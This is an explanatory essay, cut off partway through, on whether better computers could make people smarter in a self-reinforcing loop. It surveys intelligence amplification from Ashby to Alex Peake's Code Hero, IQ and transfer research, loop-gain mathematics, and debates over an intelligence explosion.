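# Would smarter machines make people smarter, who then build smarter machines?

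## The proposed loop and what it claims

The human-machine loop is a proposed cycle in which better computers make people more intelligent, and more intelligent people build better computers. In its usual form, the cycle runs through education. Children who learn from better teaching software grow up more capable than their parents, and some become engineers who design machines that teach the next generation even better. Versions of the idea date from the 1950s and belong to a tradition called intelligence amplification, which uses technology to extend human thinking. Artificial intelligence (AI), by contrast, is the attempt to build machines that think on their own.

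The proposal sounds like a single claim, but it contains four, and the failure of any one breaks the cycle:

1. Better machines teach better.
2. Better teaching raises general ability, and not only knowledge of the subject.
3. Abler people build better machines.
4. Machines still have room to improve.

Most of the doubt is about link 2. A child who learns algebra from an excellent program will know more algebra, but the loop requires that she also get better at problems the program never covered, because no syllabus can cover the design of a computer that does not yet exist. Link 3 sounds almost obviously true, though progress in computing also depends on money, the number of engineers and how hard the remaining problems are. Link 4 depends on physics and engineering, including whether Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continues. Even if all four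 links hold, a full turn of the loop takes about two decades, the time between teaching a child and that child designing computers (the generational lag). Whether the gains would then grow or die away depends on how much of each gain carries over to the next turn.

### Earlier versions, from Ashby to Vinge

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, supplied the founding argument in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control and feedback in animals and machines. Ashby noticed that nearly all test questions and puzzles require picking one element from a certain set, so what people call intellectual power might amount to a "power of appropriate selection". Engineers already knew how to amplify selection, so it seemed to follow that they could amplify intellect too. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) compares this with amplifying muscle power. Humanity's great gain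 in mechanical strength came from the steam engine, which lets a small effort at the controls direct a large flow of power, and not from breeding stronger labourers.

TIME's *Science* column quoted the remark behind the design, that any random sequence, if long enough, "will contain all the answers". One part of the machine would generate possibilities blindly, and another would reject those that failed a test chosen by the operator. There are about 2 × 10^28 possible strings of twenty letters, and a machine that checked a billion of them a second would need some 600 billion years to check them all, so the machine's usefulness depends nearly entirely on how well the selector narrows the search. Ashby asserted something close to link 3, that a person with an amplifier can solve problems that the person could not solve alone. Designing a better amplifier is presumably one of those problems.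 The scheme involves no teaching and leaves the operator's own brain unchanged.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider looked forward to a very close partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Computers of the day could help with a problem only after somebody had formulated it, and Licklider wanted them to help with the formulating. He acknowledged that no such partnership existed yet, and wrote the paper to name the idea and list the research it required. His claim was about the pair, which he hoped would think "as no human brain has ever thought".

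Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed a loop in his report *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He wanted to make people more capable of approaching complex problems, so that they could find faster and better solutions and solve some problems that had seemed insoluble. He aimed to improve the whole system of a person, their language, tools and methods, and their training in using them. In a section on the plan's "regenerative feature", he proposed that researchers first build tools for their own work, since each improvement would speed up the next. His laboratory tried this, and by the mid-1960s the team was writing its software on the system it was building, which it showed to the public in 1968. Engelbart thus asserted link 3, assumed link 4, and included a narrow form of link 1, in which people learn to use the tools. The laboratory is limited evidence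 that a group can use its tools to improve them, at least for several rounds. But its progress depended on outside money, and in the 1970s the money dwindled and a number of its engineers left for Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto.

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a version of the loop without people. His essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". His version drops links 1 and 2, replaces people with machines in link 3, and assumes link 4 without stating it. The argument has been very influential, but for decades it was made only in words. Eliezer Yudkowsky,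 a writer on the risks of advanced AI, observed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that nobody had formally modelled smarter agents producing still smarter ones, and quoted a 2010 survey by the researcher Anders Sandberg that found "a notable lack of models".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought people back into the loop. His 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* is best known for its forecast of superhuman machines, but in it he also argued that intelligence amplification was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He remarked that somebody with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. The person in this example has not changed, and would get their old score without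 the workstation.

Cardiff University's *Digital technology and cognitive scaffolding*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes a version of the loop in which minds do change. People alter their surroundings with new tools, the altered surroundings favour people who are able to cope with them, and those people's abilities lead to further tools. If this selection is biological, it needs a great many generations, and computers have existed for about three. Education is attractive because it might develop those abilities within one childhood. None of the five writers from Ashby to Vinge relied on that possibility.

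### Alex Peake's AI mentors

Alex Peake, a game developer who founded the studio Primer Labs, relied on this loop. He presented the idea in December 2010 at *Humanity+ @Caltech* (2010), a conference on using technology to surpass human biological limits, and again in an article the next year. The article reached a wide audience in July 2011 on Slashdot, a news forum popular with programmers, where the user destinyland summarised it in *Can AI Games Create Super-Intelligent Humans?* as a prediction that games would create smarter humans who would then create smarter games. Peake put the idea most briefly in a Slashdot comment, *Re:IAMA Code Hero Creator Alex Peake Ask Me Anything*, as "game AI that teaches kids how to code better game AI", with the cycle repeating until the children start to pick up traits of the mentors that helped to raise them.

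The talk, which survives in a rough live transcript, starts with an analogy from chemistry. An ordinary catalyst speeds up a reaction from outside, but in an autocatalytic reaction the product is the catalyst. Peake gave life as the best example. Chemists write the simplest case as A + B → 2B, with a rate proportional to the amount of A multiplied by the amount of B. The reaction accelerates as B accumulates, then slows and stops as A runs out. Peake's analogy includes the acceleration but leaves out the exhaustion of the raw material.

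In the talk, Peake said two things might behave this way. One was "strong AI", meaning machines with general intelligence, which did not yet exist. The other was strong intelligence amplification, a complete change in how brains form and grow. This is the most ambitious form of link 2, and Peake distinguished it from the weak amplification that search engines and the internet already provide.

Peake comes closest to describing a mechanism in a long passage on the history of computer graphics. In the early 1990s the best graphics ran on costly Silicon Graphics workstations, and the money was in films. Then the games Doom and Quake created a mass market for cheap real-time graphics, and the chip makers 3dfx and Nvidia served it with hardware that improved faster than ordinary processors. Peake recalled that Nvidia spoke of "Moore's law cubed". By 2010 game characters looked real but behaved,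 in his words, like "models with no brains". He expected the demand for cleverer characters to do for AI what Quake had done for graphics, and that demand to come from education, a market he put at ten times the size. He spoke of "a Moore's law for Ai", an idea he credited to someone the transcript calls "Jessie Shell", probably the game designer Jesse Schell. This is a reasonable argument about investment, since a hit game can draw money into a technology, which may then improve quickly, but it gives no reason to think that the children who play the game will become more intelligent.

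Peake turned to fiction for a picture of that part. Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age* (1995) is set in a world where molecular manufacturing has made most goods nearly free, and rival tribes compete through the quality of their schools. The most successful tribe teaches so thoroughly that its children risk growing up too conformist to invent anything, so one of its elders commissions the Young Lady's Illustrated Primer, an interactive book that tells its reader a fairy tale about herself and adapts it as she grows. A stolen copy reaches a poor girl who, as Peake put it in the interview *Sunday Sidebar* (2012), "becomes the smartest girl that ever lived". He said in the same interview that the novel "was not the source of my idea". He read it because so many people mentioned it when they heard the idea, and he then modeled his planned teaching game on the book and called it Primer.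 The plot counts against his use of the novel, because a human actress, working at a distance, reads the girl's book aloud to her for years, and Stephenson emphasizes their bond.

The talk reports no before-and-after test scores and does not compare children who had AI mentors with children who did not. Its evidence that computers can transform a young mind is Peake's own youth. At 13 he was playing SimLife, a game about genes and evolution, and wishing that magic worked. Programming came to seem like magic that did. But his father also taught him about inventing, his mother taught him about art, and his school sent him to a university professor of computer graphics, so the software is unlikely to have been the only influence. Some readers' comments on destinyland's summary were scathing. One argued that the games that succeed, such as World of Warcraft and FarmVille, are those that best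 exploit the brain's reward mechanisms, while games that teach multiplication bore children. Peake was aware of the problem, since his own test for a finished product was whether players would find it "ridiculously fun and addictive", but it remains hard to make a game that passes that test and also satisfies a teacher.

Peake tried to do so with Code Hero. The player moves through a three-dimensional world with a gun that copies and fires pieces of JavaScript, first altering existing code, later writing new code, and finally making games in Unity, a commercial game engine. Peake described Code Hero as a prequel to Primer, meant to train programmers because the world had too few to write all the teaching games it needed. He liked to tell the story of Aaron, a volunteer who met the team through the game's built-in chat system, discussed what was wrong with it, and then rebuilt it. Aaron was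 a user who improved the tool, as in Engelbart's circle, but he had not learned to program from Code Hero, as Peake's circle required.

The project's crowdfunding campaign on Kickstarter closed in February 2012 with $170,000 from 7,459 backers, well over its $100,000 goal. It had promised a full game in six months. Engadget's *Code Hero, one year later* (2013) reported that Peake had run out of money, a beta version had only just become available for download, and backers were discussing a lawsuit. Peake said the funds had paid for nine months of development, and he blamed himself for missing deadlines and communicating too little. Updates continued into 2017, but Looper's *Why Code Hero Was A Huge Kickstarter Disaster* concluded that the studio never came close to finishing. The failure of a small company that underestimated its budget is weak evidence against the theory behind its product.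 Code Hero could have tested links 1 and 2, but it produced no measurements of either.

### What "more intelligent" would have to mean

Testing link 2 requires a measure of general ability, and the usual one is IQ, which scores people relative to one another. Test makers give the same questions to a large sample of people, set the average at 100, and scale the scores so that the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people spread around the average, equals 15 points. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A whole population can therefore improve and still average 100 once the test makers draw a new sample, so measuring the improvement requires comparing performance on the same questions.

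Researchers in education report their results in SDs too. They take the average score of the pupils who had the new program, subtract the average of those who did not, and divide by the SD. A result of 1 SD would lift an average pupil above about 84 per cent of the comparison group, and 0.2 SD above about 58 per cent. A gain of 0.2 SD on an IQ test is 3 points, but the same gain on an algebra exam can't be converted into IQ points, as enthusiasts for educational technology sometimes assume it can.

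What IQ tests aim to estimate is general cognitive ability, or g. Early in the twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. He proposed that each score has two parts, which in modern notation look like this:

score on test *i* = λ*i* × g + s*i* + error

Here g is the same for all of a person's tests, λ*i* measures how strongly test *i* depends on g, and s*i* is the skill specific to that test. In a broad set of tests, g typically accounts for about 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people. Psychologists still argue about whether g corresponds to any single thing in the brain. This formula matters for the human-machine loop because a score can rise when either g or s*i* rises, and we can't tell which from one test.

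The psychologist Raymond Cattell drew a further distinction between fluid ability, the capacity to reason through unfamiliar problems, and crystallised ability, the knowledge and practised skill that show up in vocabulary or arithmetic. Teaching adds to crystallised ability almost by definition. It is harder to establish whether teaching also adds to fluid ability, and researchers often use Raven's matrices to test this. Each item is a grid of abstract patterns, commonly three by three, with the last one missing. The test-taker has to work out the rules that govern the rows and columns and choose the missing piece from a set of options. Because the items require no reading and very little school knowledge, many psychologists consider the test one of the best single measures of g.

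People can still be coached for a reasoning test. A child who spends a month on matrix puzzles will get better at them, but may not get better at reasoning in general. Psychologists speak of near transfer when practice improves performance on similar tasks, and of far transfer when it improves performance on quite different ones. Link 2 is a claim of far transfer. To establish it, a trial would have to find gains, both at first and some years later, on several tests that resemble neither the lessons nor one another.

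Part of Peake's plan could work without far transfer. If a game teaches children to program, and some of them grow up to program better games, the loop needs only knowledge of programming. That would be useful, but it is a way to train more programmers, as universities already do, and its effects would level off once everybody with the talent and inclination had learned. The prediction of ever more intelligent people does need far transfer.

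### With the machine and without it

In Vinge's workstation example, the result of any test depends on whether the person can use the machine during it. In *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology* (1990), the educational psychologist Gavriel Salomon drew a distinction that researchers still use. He separated effects *with* a computer, the better performance of a person working in partnership with it, from effects *of* a computer, the lasting, generalisable changes that the partnership leaves in the person.

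A pocket calculator illustrates the difference between an effect with a technology and an effect of it. A twelve-year-old with a calculator can divide 8,211 by 17 and get 483 in seconds, which is a large effect with the technology. The effect of the technology is the change in how well she solves similar problems without the calculator after she has used it. She may improve because seeing so many results gave her a feel for numbers, or she may do just as well as before. She may also get worse, because the calculator did the dividing and she got no practice. That is the danger in what psychologists call cognitive offloading, letting a device do mental work that the person would otherwise do. Her performance with the calculator can't be used to determine how her unaided performance has changed.

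How people use the device seems to matter. TIME's *How to Use Technology to Make You Smarter* described a study in which adults who tried arithmetic problems themselves before getting the answer from a calculator did as well on a later test as adults who had used no calculator. The equal scores suggest that using the calculator this way did no harm, but they are not evidence that it helped. The result fits the claim in *Partners in Cognition*, by Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), that both kinds of effect depend on the person's mindful engagement, as opposed to passive acceptance of the machine's output. Salomon suggested two ways a lasting effect might form. A tool can make new demands that stretch a skill, or a person can gradually learn to do mentally what they first did with the tool, much as the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that children internalise what they first do with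 other people.

Salomon and colleagues also asked whether intelligence is a property of the individual or of the joint system of person and machine. If it belongs to the joint system, then better computers make people more intelligent by definition, and link 2 holds without any teaching or evidence. Perkins (1993) went some way in this direction, concentrating on effects with technology and on thinking as something that people spread over notebooks, instruments and colleagues. This is a defensible way to describe how work gets done, but the educational version of the loop promises children whose own minds are better. Link 2 therefore depends on effects of technology, and a fair test of it would have pupils work alone.

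Link 3 does not require anyone's unaided ability to rise, because better machines can help engineers build better machines without it. An engineer can lay out a new chip with design software, and the chip is no worse if she could not have drawn it by hand. Salomon and Perkins (2013), in *Do technologies make us smarter?*, describe a further route they call effects *through* technology, in which a tool reorganises an activity instead of merely speeding it up, as the spreadsheet did for financial planning. Engelbart's circle runs on effects of these kinds, so it skips links 1 and 2 and does not have to wait for a new generation to grow up.

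One of the Slashdot readers argued against Peake in 2011 that each round of the educational loop would take decades, and that an AI much better than human teachers should be able to improve itself long before its pupils were old enough to reprogram it. Licklider's division of labour suggests a possible reply. As long as people choose the goals and judge the results, the quality of their judgement limits the partnership, and no tool can replace all of that judgement. The slow route through the classroom can add to the fast one only if teaching can improve the judgement that people bring to the machine.

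## What the mathematics of the loop requires

The loop gain is the share of an improvement that comes back after one full turn of the human-machine loop, and it determines whether the improvement grows or dies away. If one step of progress in machines raises people's average ability by *a* SDs, and a one-SD rise in average ability leads to *b* further steps, then the gain is *ab*. A step can be any fixed amount of improvement, such as a doubling of the computing power that a thousand dollars buys, and the choice does not affect the gain. If a step were two doublings, *a* would be twice as large and *b* half as large, so *ab* would be the same.

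Both numbers include only effects that the loop causes. Computers would keep improving for some time even if no child ever learned from one, so *b* includes only steps beyond those. Links 1 and 2 determine *a*, and a program that raises algebra marks without raising general ability leaves *a* at zero. Link 3 determines *b*, and link 4 determines whether *b* falls as machines improve. Because the two numbers are multiplied, the loop has no gain if either is zero.

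### Gains below and above one

Suppose somebody pushes machines one step ahead of where they would otherwise have been. The first turn of the loop returns *ab* steps, the second returns *ab* times that amount, and so on:

total = 1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + (*ab*)³ + …

Everything after the first term is *ab* times the whole series, so the total equals 1 + *ab* × total, which rearranges to

total = 1 / (1 − *ab*)

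The formula holds only when *ab* is below 1, so that each turn adds less than the one before. If *ab* is exactly 1, every turn adds the same amount, and if it is above 1, every turn adds more than the last. In both cases the total grows without limit.

If *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3 (illustrative values, not estimates), one step of machine progress raises average ability by 0.2 SD, which in turn produces 0.06 of a further step. Over all rounds, the total is 1/0.94, or about 1.06 steps, so the loop adds only about 6 per cent to the first step. If a step is a doubling of computing power, the power grows 2.09-fold instead of twofold. A gain of 1 would require a much larger *a* or *b*. Either each step would have to raise average ability by 3.3 SD, or 50 IQ points, with *b* still at 0.3, or one SD of ability would have to yield five steps of progress, with *a* still at 0.2.

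| Loop gain (*ab*) | Total after five turns | Total in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 9.9 | no limit |

Five turns through the classroom take a century. In that time, a gain of 1.2 produces only about twice as much total progress as a gain of 0.9, although the total approaches a limit at 0.9 and grows without limit at 1.2. A loop can also be useful without growing indefinitely. If ordinary investment supplies ten steps of progress in every generation, a gain of 0.06 eventually raises that to about 10.6.

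The same arithmetic applies to a nuclear reactor. Yudkowsky opens *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with this example, as a simple case rather than an argument by analogy. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a uranium pile. After each pull the neutron level rose and then settled at a new height, as the formula predicts for a gain below 1. After the last pull k was 1.0006, and the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down.

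For minds, Yudkowsky calls the corresponding quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment. With k below 1, efforts to improve intelligence fizzle. With k slightly above 1, growth is steady and compounding, as it has been in the world economy. With k far above 1 and a short delay, there is an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers stated a similar condition for machines. His "proportionality thesis", which Yudkowsky quotes, holds that among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design, which amounts to a gain of 1. Machines that can design machines will produce an explosion only if something like this thesis is true, though Good thought an explosion would follow "unquestionably". The educational loop needs the same result from two conversions in a row, because smarter machines must make people smarter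 and those people must then build smarter machines.

### Twenty years a turn

The gain determines whether the loop runs away, but the speed also depends on the generational lag. A gain of 1.2 is enough for growth without end, but if each turn takes 20 years, the extra progress grows by about 0.9 per cent a year (a factor of 1.2^(1/20)) and takes about 76 years to double. *Can Intelligence Explode?*, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the world's output doubles every fifteen years. To grow that fast with a 20-year lag, the loop would need a gain of about 2.5.

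Fermi's pile shows how much a delay can slow growth when the gain stays the same. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of short-lived fission products, and without them k would have been only 0.9946. The reaction could therefore grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived. According to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, if the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

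Some models of self-improving machines predict a singularity in the mathematical sense, meaning growth that passes every finite level before a fixed date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) proved that a loop with a fixed lag can't produce one, because only a finite number of turns fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be enormous. If every turn adds the square of the level already reached, a loop that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million on the fifth turn. Those five turns would still take a century, and returns would have to rise steeply with every generation.

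For a true singularity, the turns of the loop have to get shorter, and quickly. Ord recounts a model that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published in 1985. In the model, computing speed first doubles in two years. Because the machines are doing the research, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The educational equivalent would be a first generation of engineers who took twenty years to grow up and train, a second who took ten, and a third who took five. Good software might take a few years off an education. Ord thinks it very unlikely that any such loop can make its turns arbitrarily short, and this seems especially unlikely for a loop in which each generation has to grow up first.

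### When the returns shrink

The formula treats *a* and *b* as constants, which they probably are not. Suppose the gain starts at 1.2 and falls by 10% each turn, to 1.08, then 0.97, then 0.87. The extra progress per turn peaks at about 1.3 steps on the second turn, then dwindles, and the total levels off at about 8.2 steps. With a constant gain of 1.2, the total would pass 32 steps by the tenth turn and keep rising. An observer would have trouble telling the two loops apart for the first two or three turns.

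Either side of the loop could cause such a decline. On the human side, part of the benefit of a good teaching program comes from replacing bad teaching, which can happen only once. Hutter adds a more basic limit, the finite capacity of the human brain. He argues that if people extend their minds with machines, any explosive growth would be in the artificial part, and the biological part would eventually become superfluous. This limit implies that *a* must fall towards zero at some point, but it doesn't establish how far away that point is, and people could become much more capable before they reached it.

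On the machine side, problems may get harder as the easy ones run out. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky sets out the pessimistic case without endorsing it. For many tasks in computing, steady improvement in performance requires exponentially more work, so *w* units of work return only about log(*w*). With logarithms to base 2, a thousand units of work return about ten. Reinvesting those ten brings the total to 1,010 units, which still return about ten, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. In this scenario, a machine copy of John von Neumann, the mathematician who did much to shape the modern computer, does less interesting work than he did because he has already made the accessible discoveries. People educated to von Neumann's level would face the same problem. The philosopher David Thorstad also expects diminishing returns to hold back machine intelligence, according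 to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper against the singularity hypothesis.

Economists have a standard way to write these effects down. In a model by Charles Jones that Ord reviews, technology of quality A improves at the rate

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β, which is positive, allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed workforce, A grows more slowly than exponentially. But when AI systems do the research, doubling their efficiency doubles the labour that a given stock of computers can perform, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A then rises if λ is greater than β.

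The same equation describes the educational loop, but with a weaker link between machine quality and research labour. If better teaching raises the effective labour of human researchers in proportion to A^α, growth speeds up only when αλ is greater than β. For AI researchers, α is 1. For people, α would be 1 only if each doubling of machine quality led, through the schools, to a doubling of what the research workforce could do. That seems far too much to expect of a teaching program, though a smaller α would still offset part of β.

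A post on the blog of CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, applies diminishing returns to Good's argument. If machine intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then over a time T it grows roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. The writer, who had studied complexity theory, found it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, but acknowledged that nobody can be sure. Chess may be a less clear example than it looks because, as Ord points out, the usual Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' scores gives the odds that one beats the other. A program whose Elo rating rises in a straight line is improving exponentially by the basic measure.

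The units of *a* and *b* have the same weakness. An SD describes where people stand relative to one another, so we have no reason to assume that moving the average from 100 to 115 adds as much inventive power as moving it from 115 to 130. If the two gains differ, *b* would change between generations even if engineering got no easier or harder.

A hard ceiling has a similar effect to diminishing returns but enters the equations differently. The simplest case is the logistic equation:

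rate of growth = *k*A − *k*A²/K

Here *k* is a growth constant unrelated to Fermi's, and K is the ceiling. When A is far below K, the second term is negligible and the growth looks exponential. When A reaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. The result is an S-shaped curve. Ord expects that even explosive growth in AI would probably level off this way, perhaps well short of the limits of intelligence, because the hardware, methods or training data could reach their limits first.

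### Why Engelbart's tools did not run away

Engelbart's laboratory is the nearest thing to a historical test of a loop between people and computers, and it did not produce runaway improvement. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, based on blog posts from late 2008, disagreed about why. In Hanson's terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second, and sometimes tools aid each other in a circle. He imagined a company called UberTool that has found a circle so productive that it plans to improve its tools in private until it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

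He then asked what odds people should have given Engelbart, who had a skilled team and knew in detail what such tools would look like. The team's software does not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving that software. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern programs would have helped much. He argued that a good tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few large ones, and that these insights usually come from a big community of builders and users.

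Yudkowsky's argument relied heavily on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought that recursivity and the advantages that accumulate from earlier wins explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and did not see why AI systems would have more of a cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools. Yudkowsky later titled a chapter "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive".

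Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had a measurement of the laboratory's gain, so the case can't decide between their explanations, and both could be partly right. If Hanson is right, a few brilliant graduates of an excellent program would make little difference to the educational loop, but a modest improvement in a whole generation might make more, because it would reach the many people who supply the small insights. Yudkowsky's explanation is less encouraging, because by his measure of speed the educational loop, whose output takes twenty years to become an input, is among the least recursive anyone has proposed.

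### People, tools and societies

Tim Tyler, a writer on evolution and technology, argued that the loop has already started. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, the self-improving system is the combination of people and machines, which he calls the man-machine symbiosis. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers or build one without sophisticated machinery. When Tyler began programming, he wrote machine code for a computer with 32K of memory and spent much of his effort saving space. Compilers and other tools later took over that work. He expected machines to take over the rest of programming gradually, with people checking the code less and less often, so that there would be no sudden jump when people were no longer involved.

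Tyler anticipated the objection that individual people are not getting more intelligent. He replied that networks of people and machines design today's computers, and that these networks are improving. This is good evidence that a loop exists with a gain above zero, but not that the gain is 1 or more. Tools would also help to make better tools in a loop with a gain of 0.5, with money and a growing workforce supplying the rest of the improvement. Nearly all of his examples are effects with technology, so they have little bearing on *a*, which concerns what people can do unaided.

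François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, agreed that people and their tools form a self-improving system, but argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces his main points. Chollet held that intelligence is always suited to a particular situation, that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that most human intelligence resides in civilisation, not in brains. He also argued that self-improving systems meet bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions, so in practice they "tend to display linear or sigmoidal" (S-shaped) improvement.

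Chollet thought that our environment, not our brain, is currently the bottleneck to our intelligence, which helps the case for the educational loop. A better teacher changes a child's environment, so if he is right, *a* might be larger than it would be if biology were the constraint. But if general intelligence does not exist, better teaching can't raise it, and link 2 can only mean improvement at particular kinds of task. His empirical claim about self-improving systems is also weaker than the title of his essay. An S-shaped curve can rise a very long way before it flattens, and although past systems levelled off, future ones need not all do so soon.

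The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied in December 2017. He agreed with parts of the essay, including that high intelligence alone rarely explains why a particular person changed history, but he disagreed about the trend. He argued that scientific progress has been accelerating because people use it to make more progress. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. He expected the acceleration to continue through better tools and better understanding, rather than through simulated populations of geniuses. Barak's examples support the kind of loop Tyler described. However, science also gained many more workers and much more money over the same period, so the acceleration alone does not show how much the loop contributed.

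Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take the social side of the argument further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of combining minds, not from an upgrade to individual minds. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations without anyone having to reconstruct it all, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from "centaurs", shifting groups of people and AI agents that work together.

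Yudkowsky gives a similar account of this history in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, observing that people gained agriculture, science and computers but could never use them to give themselves larger or faster brains. To Evans and colleagues, this history suggests that intelligence can grow without improvements to individual minds, so they expect it to go on growing through society. Yudkowsky sees a reason to distrust history as a guide, because a mind that could improve its own workings would have a source of growth that people have always lacked.

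The educational loop depends on the answer. If such improvement was unnecessary, *b* may be small, and a society that wants better computers would gain more from organising its engineers well than from raising their average ability. If it was unavailable, we can learn little from the past record about a loop that did raise ability. Peake's strong amplification, which involves a complete change in how brains form, would be such a loop. An ordinary gain from good lessons is much closer to what schools have been doing for centuries, so the record is relevant to it.

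### Faster loops beside the classroom

The Slashdot reader who answered Peake in 2011 argued that machines would improve themselves long before a generation of pupils grew up, and had a sound mathematical point. If the classroom loop has a gain of 1.2 every twenty years, and a loop in which machines help to improve machines has a gain of only 1.02 every year, then over twenty years the classroom loop increases its contribution by 20 per cent and the machine loop by 49 per cent. Events have also supported the objection. A child who was six when Peake gave his talk in December 2010 turned 22 in 2026. By then, as Ord notes, AI systems had helped to design faster algorithms and to write the code for new AI systems.

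Defenders of a partnership between people and machines can reply that adults can use new tools immediately, as Engelbart's circle did. This removes most of the delay, but the faster such a loop runs, the less it depends on classroom teaching.

Speed matters less if the loops are all weak. Let *c* be the gain of the fast loop, in which adults and machines put new tools straight to work. Both loops feed the same machines, so their gains add, and as long as the sum is below 1,

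total = 1 / (1 − *ab* − *c*)

The lag does not appear in this formula, so it affects how long the total takes to arrive but not how large it is. If *c* is 0.5, the total without the classroom is 2, and a classroom gain of 0.06 raises it to about 2.3. If *c* is 0.9, the total without the classroom is 10, and the same gain raises it to 25. A weak loop can therefore matter a great deal when it runs beside one that is already close to sustaining itself, as Fermi's delayed neutrons did when they lifted the pile from 0.9946 to just above 1.

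If *c* alone exceeds 1, the faster loop runs away by itself and the classroom hardly affects the outcome. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this could happen, citing evidence that feedback loops in automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns. The educational loop is therefore most useful in a fairly narrow range, where the fast loop is strong but not quite self-sustaining. Even there, its contribution would take decades to arrive, and *c* would probably change in that time.

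### Why "possible but uncertain"

This mathematics doesn't rule out the human-machine loop. The loop exists if *a* and *b* are both positive, and it would keep growing for as long as their product stayed at 1 or more. A fixed lag still allows growth, but not infinite growth in finite time. The arguments from ceilings imply that a runaway would end, but provide little basis for estimating when.

The theory also gives no value for *a* or *b*. Chalmers's list of obstacles, as Hutter summarises it, covers things that could keep the gain down, but does not show that any of them will. It includes limits to intelligence, failure to take off, diminishing returns, disasters, deliberate prevention and disinclination, which both men considered the most likely. It also includes a failure of correlation, in which one capacity improves without improving the others. In the educational loop, that would mean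 test scores rising without a rise in ability.

"Possible but uncertain" describes this state of knowledge and doesn't mean the odds are even. Measuring *a* and *b* would help, though perhaps less than hoped. Suppose careful studies put *a* at 0.2, give or take 0.1, and *b* at 5, give or take 2. The gain could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1, so the loop might soon fade or might more than double its output every generation. Ord raises a deeper problem about AI that also applies here. Without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out a runaway, because poor returns could later improve and good ones could worsen.

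Measurements can still change how likely a runaway seems, and a low value of *a* would be more informative than a high one. If *a* were large, the outcome would still depend on *b*, but a small *a* would make a runaway hard to believe because *b* would have to be very large. For example, if a full step of machine progress raised unaided ability by 0.02 SD, less than a third of an IQ point, one SD of ability would have to produce fifty further steps just to keep the loop going.

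## Trials of computers and mental training before generative AI

Researchers have been testing whether computers make children more intelligent since the early 1980s, when schools began to buy computers in large numbers. No trial has measured *a*, the rise in average ability from one step of machine progress. Several have measured a related effect, whether children who get a computer, or learn to program one, do better on reasoning tests without it. Psychologists have also tried to train reasoning and memory directly. Tutoring software has produced far larger gains than any of these, but on tests of the subject it taught.

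### Computers given to children

Romania's government offered poor families with school-age children vouchers worth €200 towards a home computer. It could not afford one for every applicant, so it gave them to the families with the lowest income per head until the money ran out. Families just under the cut-off had nearly the same income as those just over it, so any later difference between their children probably came from the vouchers. The economists Ofer Malamud and Cristian Pop-Eleches made this comparison in *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (2011), using a survey of more than 3,000 families about a year after the 2008 vouchers went out.

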